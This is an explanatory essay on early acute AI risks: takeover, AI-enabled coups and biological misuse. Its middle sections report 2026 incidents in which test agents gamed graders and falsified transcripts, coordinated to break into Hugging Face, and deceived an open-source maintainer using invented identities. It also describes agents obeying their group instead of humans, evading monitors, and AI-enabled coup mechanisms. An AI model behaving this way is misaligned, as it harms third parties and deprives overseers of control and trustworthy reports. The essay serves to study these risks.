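# Early acute risks from advanced AI: misalignment, coups and biological misuse

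## What makes a risk early, acute and live

Early acute risks from advanced AI are catastrophes that could happen in the first years when AI systems do much of the skilled intellectual work that people do now. They could unfold within days or months and would be hard to undo. Three have drawn much of the attention. In an AI takeover, AI systems might act against the intentions of the companies that built them and gain lasting control over human institutions. In an AI-enabled coup, a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might seize a country by using AI in place of human supporters. A terrorist or a cult might also use AI to make a biological weapon.

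In a takeover the AI system does the harm, in a coup leaders and insiders do it, and in a biological attack malicious users do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts severe harms in a similar way, by which actor has bad intent, because guarding against a hostile person takes different measures from guarding against a hostile machine. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) The paper defines misuse as a user deliberately directing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, and misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm the developer did not intend. It treats mistakes separately, such as an AI system burning out a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

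Coups fit this scheme badly. If the head of an AI company tells the company's own model to help overthrow a government, nobody is acting against the developer's wishes. Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) lists "misuse for seizing power" separately from the AI system's own aims and from misuse for destruction. Distinguishing risks by who causes them also has a practical use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI do what people want plausibly raise the risk that people will use it to do something terrible.

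Misalignment matters most in AI agents. An agent is a language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) connected to tools such as a web browser and given a goal to pursue over many steps. In the broad sense, an agent is misaligned if it pursues the wrong goal or uses the wrong means. For example, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, which was not part of their assignment.

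### The early transition period

The early transition period is the span of years in which AI takes over much skilled cognitive work, including AI research, while people still run most physical and military systems. It is a working term without agreed boundaries. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, describes "the AGI transition" going very badly "in the next decade or so", and most usage is no more precise. The LessWrong wiki defines a similar-sounding phrase, *acute risk period*, as the entire time in which humanity is able to destroy its own civilisation. That period includes the nuclear age and could last for centuries, and a disaster within it could be fast or slow.

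Under the second half of the definition, hard power, the ability to compel by physical force, stays in human hands for at least part of the period. While people still drive the tanks, repair the power stations and do the laboratory work, any person or machine trying to take over a state has to persuade, replace or defeat those people.

The idea that these dangers belong together comes chiefly from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which the research organisation Forethought published in March 2025. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. The paper's argument starts from growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On the trends the paper describes, the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year and the computing power available to run models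 grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of "AI researchers" that companies could run grows about 25-fold. If AI and human research effort were equal one day, at one unit each, then a year later human effort would be 1.04 units, AI effort would be 25, and the total would have risen thirteenfold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse infer from this that a century's worth of technological progress could fit into a decade. In their replay of the twentieth century at ten times the speed, three months separate the start of the Manhattan Project from Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Elections, court cases and human thought do not speed up with technology in this picture, so several dangers arrive in quick succession, each before institutions have dealt with the last. They list AI takeover, new weapons and the concentration of power, along with slower issues such as the rights of digital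 minds and the ownership of resources in space.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that alignment is not the only problem worth working on now, because some dangers come too early for a very capable and well-behaved AI to solve them. They expect people to try to seize power before AI systems do, since a takeover is easier when AI assists willing humans who already hold some power, and whoever succeeds would then control the later and better AI.

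How fast AI will advance is still disputed. More research effort does not guarantee proportionate results, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower gains wherever progress needs expensive or lengthy experiments, as in drug development. But the three risks do not depend equally on explosive growth. A model can help a novice through a laboratory procedure without a tenfold speed-up in science, whereas a robot army that one person could build and command probably does need something like it. Slower progress would space the dangers further apart, leaving more time to learn from each.

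By the autumn of 2026 the transition had clearly begun in software. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. As for AI research, Anthropic's head, Amodei, wrote in January that AI was already producing much of the company's code. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Developers keep the strongest models closed, on their own servers. An open-weight model is one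 whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run or modify it without the developer's safeguards. These models trail the closed ones by a clear margin. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on Artificial Analysis's general index (September 2026), while the best open-weight score was 46.3, which Xiaomi claimed for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro (SiliconANGLE, September 2026).

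MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a "trigger point" for the intelligence explosion, such as the automation of half of machine-learning researchers' labour, because people might otherwise never recognise a series of modest advances as a turning point. Anthropic's 26% is below that example threshold, and leading a piece of work under supervision is not quite the same as automating it.

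### Acute and gradual harm

Acute harm unfolds within days to months and is hard to reverse. The definition needs a timescale because what counts as acute depends on the period considered. In an interview excerpted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch takes "acute" to mean confined in space and time, but adds that even existential risk is acute on a geological timescale.

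Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes a sudden loss of control, in which a single very capable AI system carries out a plan, from a gradual one, in which AI displaces workers across the economy until most people have lost both their income and their influence. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It disputes the philosopher Toby Ord's view of a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", arguing that smaller harms can add up until they pass a critical threshold. That seems right, and harms are no less serious for being gradual, but they do leave time to notice and correct them. An acute harm leaves little or no time, so the defences have to be in place beforehand.

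The line between acute and gradual risks is not sharp. Chin's own parallel for gradual loss of control is the Flash Crash of 2010, when American shares lost almost a trillion dollars in value and rebounded within half an hour, after traders had spent years handing their work to algorithms.

An elected leader who dismantles the checks on his power over several years does gradual harm. Each step, such as packing a court or capturing a broadcaster, takes months, and voters or judges can still undo it. The last step could be acute. MacAskill and Moorhouse include the "self-coup", a seizure of full control by people already in office, among the dangers of automated armies. A leader whose soldiers and police are machines that obey only him could seize full control in weeks, and nobody could easily reverse it. The years of erosion therefore count as gradual harm that weakens defences, and the final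 seizure counts as acute. Drawing the line by speed has a real drawback, because the definition then excludes a leader who never makes such a move but hollows out the state until elections mean nothing.

A single large cyberattack can be over in hours, but engineers can often restore the systems afterwards. The Stuxnet worm, which Chin describes as the first weapon of cyberwarfare, reportedly wrecked a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant and may have delayed the nuclear programme, but did not end it. Chin writes that cyber risks are not usually considered catastrophic, but notes that some disagree. Amodei ranks them below biological risks because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill as many people and defenders have some hope of keeping up. A cyberattack would become acute in the full sense if it caused physical damage that took months to repair, such as the loss of a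 power grid in winter, or if it gave an attacker control of weapons.

### Four conditions for a live risk

A risk is live if it could lead to catastrophe with AI systems that exist or are plausibly a year or two away. Such a catastrophe requires capability, motive, access and a failure of defences, all at the same time.

The relevant capability depends on who would cause the harm. For a takeover, it is what AI agents can do by themselves. For a biological attack, it is uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing the task that comes from using AI rather than other available tools. A novice whose chance triples from one in a thousand to three in a thousand has received large uplift but will still almost certainly fail. Developers watch for dangerous capabilities by setting capability thresholds, levels defined in advance at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Shah and colleagues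 describe tying each threshold to a score on a set of tests and forecasting when models will reach it, so that the safeguards are ready. A model that crosses a threshold meets at most one of the four conditions, capability.

Motive has its ordinary meaning when applied to people, and Amodei suspects that those able to cause mass death seldom want to. For an AI system, it means a persistent tendency to pursue some aim that taking control would serve, whether or not the system has feelings.

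Access means that whoever has the motive can use the capability. Companies and governments can restrict closed models. On June 12, 2026, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An order like that can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. An open model's built-in refusals don't offer much protection either. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an existing open model far more helpful with pandemic agents. Insiders have access through their jobs. An AI agent's access depends on the permissions and network connections it has or can obtain.

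Defences include the safeguards inside a model and everything outside it, such as the monitoring of AI agents, police work, courts and soldiers who refuse an order. Nielsen regards these outside defences as the best objection to fears of AI catastrophe. Societies have mostly let innovation proceed and fixed problems as they appeared, and this has worked for thousands of technologies. He replies that it works only while capabilities grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt. He cites Admiral William Leahy, who assured President Truman, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Much of the disagreement about whether a given risk is live is over whether institutions can adapt in time, and Leahy's error is too little evidence to settle that question against such a long record of success.

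Written as a probability for a given period, the four conditions form a chain:

P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(motive, given capability) × P(access, given both) × P(defences fail, given all three)

The "given" terms matter because the conditions tend to occur together. If four conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four would be about 6%. But publishing a model's weights both provides access and removes a defence, and news that something has become feasible may give someone the idea of doing it. Treating the conditions as independent would then underestimate the risk.

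Three of the conditions can hold without the fourth. Suppose a president who has lost an election wants to stay in office, controls the government's AI systems, and faces courts that cannot enforce their rulings. He has motive and access, and the legal defences have failed. But the AI systems he has, or could have within two years, can only write orders and track opponents. He still needs soldiers and police to control the streets, and they may refuse, so an AI-enabled coup is not a live risk in that country. It would become one once it was practical to replace them with loyal machines, which is one of three mechanisms in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

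### Timing and severity

A risk's timing is when all four conditions hold at once, which may be years after the first is met. Its severity depends on how many people suffer and whether society can recover.

The American anthrax letters of 2001 show that an attack can succeed and still fall far short of catastrophe. The attacker had the skill, the will and a well-equipped laboratory, and nobody stopped the letters. Chin gives the toll as five dead and 17 infected, and defines a catastrophe as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. That threshold for deaths is hundreds of thousands of times higher than the letters' death toll. A risk therefore counts as live only if the four conditions hold for harm of catastrophic size.

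The number of deaths can also be a poor guide to whether a society recovers. The Chilean army overthrew an elected government in September 1973 and killed thousands of people, by the figures Chin reports. The dictatorship lasted 17 years. A pandemic might kill far more people and still leave institutions able to rebuild. A coup might be permanent even if it killed few, because a regime could keep AI supporters loyal far more reliably than human ones, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out. The extreme case is existential risk, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Nielsen treats catastrophe and extinction as points on a spectrum, because a disaster that kills hundreds of millions could set off wars and infrastructure collapse that kill many more.

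The earliest risks do not necessarily have the worst outcomes. Anyone who attempts an attack or a coup as soon as it becomes possible will be using the weakest AI that suffices, and may botch the attempt. But defenders may also be least prepared then.

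## Misalignment and what AI agents did in 2026

Applied to misalignment, the four conditions for a live risk become an argument with four premises:

1. Training can give AI systems aims that nobody intended.
2. Agents act on those aims when they have real access to computers and networks.
3. The agents are capable enough to do serious harm.
4. People do not stop them in time.

Before 2026, the evidence for these premises came mostly from theory and staged experiments. Between April and September 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked several real organisations that nobody had told them to attack, mostly during tests of the agents' hacking skill.

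### Reward hacking

Developers shape a language model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the grader can reward only what it measures, a model can get a high score without doing the task as intended. Researchers call this reward hacking, and training reinforces it just as it would reinforce honest work.

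OpenAI gave two examples in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack (August 2026). In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could query but not see. It got into the part of the system that held the original, copied it and handed in the copy. Another agent had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time stamp, but the site had no setting for the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights over the machine and changed the time from there. Both kinds of behaviour earned rewards, so training made them more likely. When OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the main model in the attack, it found that cheating and attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding computers had both become more common as training went on.

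Training tasks that have no honest solution make the problem worse, because only cheating earns a reward on them. OpenAI trains on too large a scale to catch every such task. Trainers also can't penalise every shortcut, because customers often want one. Most of the cheating OpenAI found was fairly mild, such as looking up answers on public websites.

A model that cheats in training may have learned only a collection of tricks. It counts as having an unintended aim here if it has learned something more general, such as satisfying the grader by whatever works, and applies that in new situations. Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, provide some evidence of this. AISI counts an agent as cheating in a hacking test if it takes a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that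 every model AISI tested did so at least occasionally. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These tests do not train the models, so the cheating had continued without the rewards that produced it. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often did not admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

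ExploitGym is a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent must use that particular flaw to obtain a secret string of characters called a flag. On July 7, 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each supposedly alone in a sealed-off computing environment. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In OpenAI's testing, 198 of them have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

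On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same internal server and left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

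Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts include each agent's "chain of thought", the notes in which a model reasons before it acts. Claims about what the agents wanted or believed rest largely on those notes.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without using the flaws. They could have submitted those flags for perfect scores, because OpenAI did not check how they had obtained them. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and wrongly concluded from it that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. They spent days trying to find out how this nonexistent check worked and how to fool it.

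The agents targeted Hugging Face because its site hosts data from AI tests, which might contain clues about the grader. On July 10 an agent found working login details that someone had left exposed on the internet. The next morning it found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to help. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board in this period joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of the machines behind Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, they went from initial access to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

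Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It marked 97 as interested in the grader, 89 as looking for solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 as interested in credentials and shared infrastructure more generally. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these labels. They found no sign that the model lied to them, but noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

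Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. For instance, the group wanted to know whether breaking a task would make it reload in an easier version, but an agent that tried this would almost certainly fail its own task. Coordinating agents therefore looked for volunteers with little time left. One agent agreed, then stalled for two hours. Another urged it to go ahead, arguing that the volunteer's score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others. The volunteer seems to have done it. Many of the volunteers believed that the grader would fail them whatever they did, because the forbidden flag already appeared in their records. If they were right, they gave up little by volunteering. At least one gave up a very large remaining budget, though it too reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

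The agents also tried to falsify their transcripts. They built tools that could show one command in a transcript while running another, or alter the result that came back, and about 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had altered. The alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests, and subtler ones would have been harder to find. In their notes, the agents described the automated grader as the target and seldom mentioned deceiving people. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless its monitors use a separate record.

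Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another asked the group about emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating real people. These concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One summed up its position as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered whether to alert a human, but none in which an agent did so.

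OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face breach. Its agents had been leaving one another notes on an internal server since May, and on May 26 an OpenAI team saw them doing this and accessing the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alarm led staff to a test run in which agents were again communicating through the server, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server, and OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company replaced the server, fixed the weakness and restarted its hacking tests two days later. OpenAI says its incident leaders did not realise at the time how important the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs.

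No one at OpenAI ended the attack either. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an unrelated process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, and OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. By then, agents running on a different internal model had found keys the earlier agents left behind and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's server.

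Several safeguards were missing. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without the standing instructions OpenAI gives its products and without the second model that reviews risky actions. When OpenAI later tested models on the same tasks with its ordinary ChatGPT setup, their tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The company infers that its customers face much less risk than the incident might suggest. That seems fair, but OpenAI says research systems often run without these protections, and companies try out their newest models on such systems first.

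### Other tests and other developers

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of their test systems through an anonymity network. They found that an agent was trying to slip malicious code into a real open-source project, and shut down every run within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run.

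By that count, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and Sol in one of 35, or 3%. These rates are poor estimates of how often agents would go out of bounds elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one long effort by one agent, which left public notes offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up.

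The main agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had stopped short of emailing one stranger. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no lasting harm, but it concedes that in several cases such harm was only narrowly avoided, because someone was alert.

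AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access to download tools, so the agents did not have to break out of anything. AISI had not told them what they could and could not do online. OpenAI points to that omission in its account, but adds that the instructions did name the networks the agents could attack. A configuration error also made some tasks look impossible by legitimate means, but AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed. AISI can't yet tell how far the agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real.

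Later that summer, AISI tried to measure the tendency in a full simulation, where no real person could get hurt. It again ran the tests with the cyber classifiers off. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI began releasing on September 3, carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software the victims already trust. Socket, a software security company, adds in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra created fake identities in these simulations too.

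OpenAI's own test gave nearly the opposite result. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives models hard or impossible tasks and records whether they go beyond their authorised targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both results could well be correct, because OpenAI modelled its test on the July attack, and a company that has just studied one kind of misbehaviour is likely to get rid of that kind first. AISI's simulation gave models a different opportunity to misbehave, so its result is the better guide to what Astra might do in a situation OpenAI had not thought of.

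At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as far back as April. Anadolu Agency reported the disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), adding that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters. Irregular, a private testing company, found more cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, including some successful break-ins, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

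The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had collected 44 cases in which large developers' agents went against what users wanted, escaped a test environment or made up results. The cases show that the behaviour is not confined to one company, but they don't show how common it is, because nobody knows how many runs passed without incident.

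### Trying too hard, or acting for the group

OpenAI and AISI both explain the attacks as by-products of agents trying to finish their tasks. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. A Hugging Face employee who helped write up the break-in similarly told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and worked rather cautiously.

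Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Nearly all the tasks the agents discussed were ones no model had solved, and nearly all the agents in the sample were looking for information about the grader. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to end up on the message board. An agent that wanted to harm Hugging Face could have deleted a great deal once it had administrator access, but one that was able to delete or restart the company's machines decided not to on ethical grounds.

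The explanation does not fit as well with how agents treated one another. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, passed on their notes as their time ran out, and took risks that could benefit only others. In some cases the group seems to have taken over the role of the people who had set the task. Agents asked the group for permission and reported security problems to it instead of to a human. The agent that stalled over its experiment had first agreed to it, reasoning that it should obey the collective.

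OpenAI has a plausible explanation for this. It trains its models to split work among copies of themselves through an official tool, and believes the habit spread to settings without it. In one of the research model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as agents passing one another data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. The agents on the message board had also received requests and assignments from other agents, and may have taken these for instructions. The terms OpenAI agreed with Wijk and colleagues did not cover investigating how the behaviour arose in training.

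On balance, the agents in July seem to have shared a narrow aim beyond their individual tasks, which was to get every agent a passing score by whatever means worked. Agents willing to end their own runs for a little information about a grader were hardly bent on survival, or on power for its own sake. But they did seek credentials and control of servers with no particular use in mind, in case the group found one, and an AI system with a much more ambitious aim would start the same way.

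Overwork on impossible tasks seems to be only part of the problem. OpenAI's hundredfold drop under its ordinary setup suggests that clear instructions and similar measures help a great deal. But in AISI's runs, an agent with a legitimate route to finishing its task still went after real people, which suggests that making the task solvable is not enough. A reader commenting on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* connects the two accounts by arguing that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator can all become useful to a system trying very hard to finish a task. In the post itself, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

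### How the developers judged the risk

OpenAI accepted that its models had been misaligned. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the models' actions as contrary to the goals of their tasks. In its technical report, the company also called the attack an outlier that came from an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That description is generous, because the same combination had been producing smaller incidents in OpenAI's own systems since May, and AISI ran into something similar within a fortnight of the attack.

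Outsiders can see so little that the developer's view carries more weight than it should. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they flagged it. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted access like that of American air-crash investigators.

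OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was both better behaved and more dangerous than its earlier models. On September 1 it named Astra as its first model to reach "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, a level above the "High" rating it had given earlier models. *Path to Astra* reports a perfect score on a test of writing attacks that exploit known software flaws. In a test on a newer set of 20 serious flaws, Astra also found and used two previously unknown ones. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

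OpenAI called Astra its best-aligned model so far. Its *Safety overview* reports that in simulated office and web-browsing work, Astra was much less likely than Sol to move money without permission, lose data or bypass controls. But the company admits that Astra could evade its monitors in adversarial tests. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra* argues that counts of misbehaviour in everyday tasks don't support general conclusions about alignment, and makes the same complaint about Anthropic. The objection is right about the dangerous cases, because a model can improve at everyday work and still do something drastic under rare conditions. AISI's simulation suggests that Astra is such a model.

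Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in July to "low" in September. The increase is small, but it matters because it followed several months in which the company studied break-ins by its own models. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work several times. It stopped all work with the research model on July 25. In August, Axios reported that the company had announced a two-week halt to the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. On September 20, an agent in another training run got past a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, according to the Press Trust of India, then paused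 all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved. The Associated Press instead linked this last pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

A few days later OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. Companies competing for customers have a strong incentive to play down this kind of problem, so a cancelled release is stronger evidence of concern than a rating.

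### How far the record supports the argument

Training has produced aims that nobody intended. OpenAI traced the cheating and the improvised teamwork to training runs that had rewarded them, and the behaviour persisted in tests that offered no reward. But the aim was to pass the tests, and these cases give no evidence that an AI system had a lasting wish to control people or to keep running after its task ended.

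Agents also act on such aims when they have real access, at least under test conditions. The cyber classifiers were off in both the attacks by OpenAI's agents and AISI's exercise, and most of the worst behaviour came from agents with very large budgets, faulty tasks or both. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The evidence is therefore strong for research and testing environments but limited for ordinary products. Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes it harder to infer their behaviour in ordinary use from their behaviour in tests, or the reverse.

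The evidence on the agents' capabilities is mixed. Several hundred agents took over much of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a well-known technology company, in a weekend, using flaws they found themselves. A criminal group with that ability could do a lot of damage. But nobody died, the agents took data of modest value, and Hugging Face got its systems back. The harm was far short of a catastrophe, and a takeover would require hard power far beyond the ability to break into servers. Cotra has described a path to takeover that starts from a rogue deployment (agents running on a company's computers without its knowledge or outside its control), and the July attack covers at most the beginning of that path.

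The record only partly supports the fourth premise, which concerns whether people stop agents in time. OpenAI failed for two months to act on what its staff and alarms had detected, and learned of the attack a week after it ended. Most of its agents had stopped before anyone intervened. AISI took three days to notice what its agent was doing and an hour to stop it. That agent tried to deceive people with invented identities and edited posts, but the project's maintainer still refused its code. None of these delays let the damage become catastrophic.

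## AI-enabled coups and the need for human supporters

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a person or small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. The AI obeys, and the danger comes from whoever gives the orders. This differs from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which AI agents carried out without being told to.

Several similar events fall outside this definition. Democratic backsliding becomes a coup only if a leader who has been weakening the checks on his power overrides them completely. In a foreign conquest, another state's forces take over. A company that dominates its market may be richer than most governments, but it hasn't seized the state as long as courts can rule against it and regulators can break it up. In an AI takeover, the AI systems themselves end up in control. *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that a coup could still turn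 into a takeover later, because a plotter might win with AI systems that had only pretended to serve him and then lose power to them.

A president who has lost an election and defies the courts still needs soldiers and police to keep him in power, and they may refuse. Suppose he uses police drones and robots to surround the legislature and break up the protests. He has clearly seized power illegitimately. The coup was AI-enabled if human police and soldiers would have refused to do what the machines did. If they would have backed him anyway, it was an ordinary self-coup with modern equipment.

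The word "illegitimate" is harder to apply. If the president had packed the constitutional court beforehand, its judges might declare his extra term lawful, and someone would have to decide whether the court itself was still legitimate. AI systems instructed to obey the law would have to decide this too.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar) uses the term more broadly, to include conventional coups that AI merely assists. In one of its scenarios, a few officers hack an AI adviser that most of the military relies on, so that it tells everyone at once that a coup already has broad support. Human soldiers still carry out the coup, but AI persuades them to join.

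### Why coups have needed people

Davidson and colleagues report that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with just a few battalions. A force that small can succeed only if the rest of the army does not intervene, and that depends largely on who those soldiers think will win.

Suppose an officer would gain a promotion by joining a successful coup and lose ten times as much, through prison or worse, by joining a failed one. Joining is worth the risk only if he thinks the chance of success is above about 91%. The threshold is lower if he also expects the winners to punish those who stayed loyal to the old government. Every other officer is making the same calculation, so the outcome depends heavily on what officers believe about one another. This is why plotters have so often rushed to the radio station to announce that they have already won. Coup attempts are rare in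 mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

Even after winning over the soldiers, a new ruler needs people to collect taxes, pay wages and keep the power on. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) describes officials who stall, leak and refuse to cooperate as a quiet protection for democracy. Ordinary workers can also resist by striking.

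AI could weaken these checks by doing the work of people who might refuse. It could also change people's beliefs about who will win, as the hacked adviser does. Misleading people only requires that they trust the machine, while replacing them requires far more advanced AI and robots, because a machine has to do everything the soldier did.

### AI that openly serves one leader

The simplest of the three mechanisms in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al.) is singular loyalty, where AI systems obey one person and everyone knows it. The plotter would probably be a head of state or senior military officer.

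First, AI takes over jobs in the army, the police or the civil service, perhaps to keep up with a rival country that is automating its forces. The leader then presses for the systems to follow his orders above all others. He can reasonably argue for this because a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces. Later he gives an unlawful order, and no human soldier is left in the chain of command to refuse it.

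For a military coup, the AI would have to control robots and drones that fully replace soldiers. A slower route through the civil service requires less. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use these powers selectively against opponents. He could also replace the staff of bodies meant to restrain him, such as an electoral commission, with AI.

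This mechanism gives others a good chance to object, because the loyalty is not hidden. Legislators, generals and suppliers can see who commands the systems and refuse to build or buy them on those terms. They have to refuse before deployment, because afterwards they would have to take the systems away from someone who already commands them.

It's not obvious which orders a military AI should obey. One that obeys every order from the top will obey an order to stage a coup. One that judges for itself whether an order is lawful might refuse a legitimate order in wartime, and few generals would accept that. A leader could also use AI to write a legal justification that persuades the military AI to take part. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest spreading control among several people. Different officers could command different groups of machines, or large operations could need approval from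 several officials, with a court able to veto them. They also suggest, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, and that each should have a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

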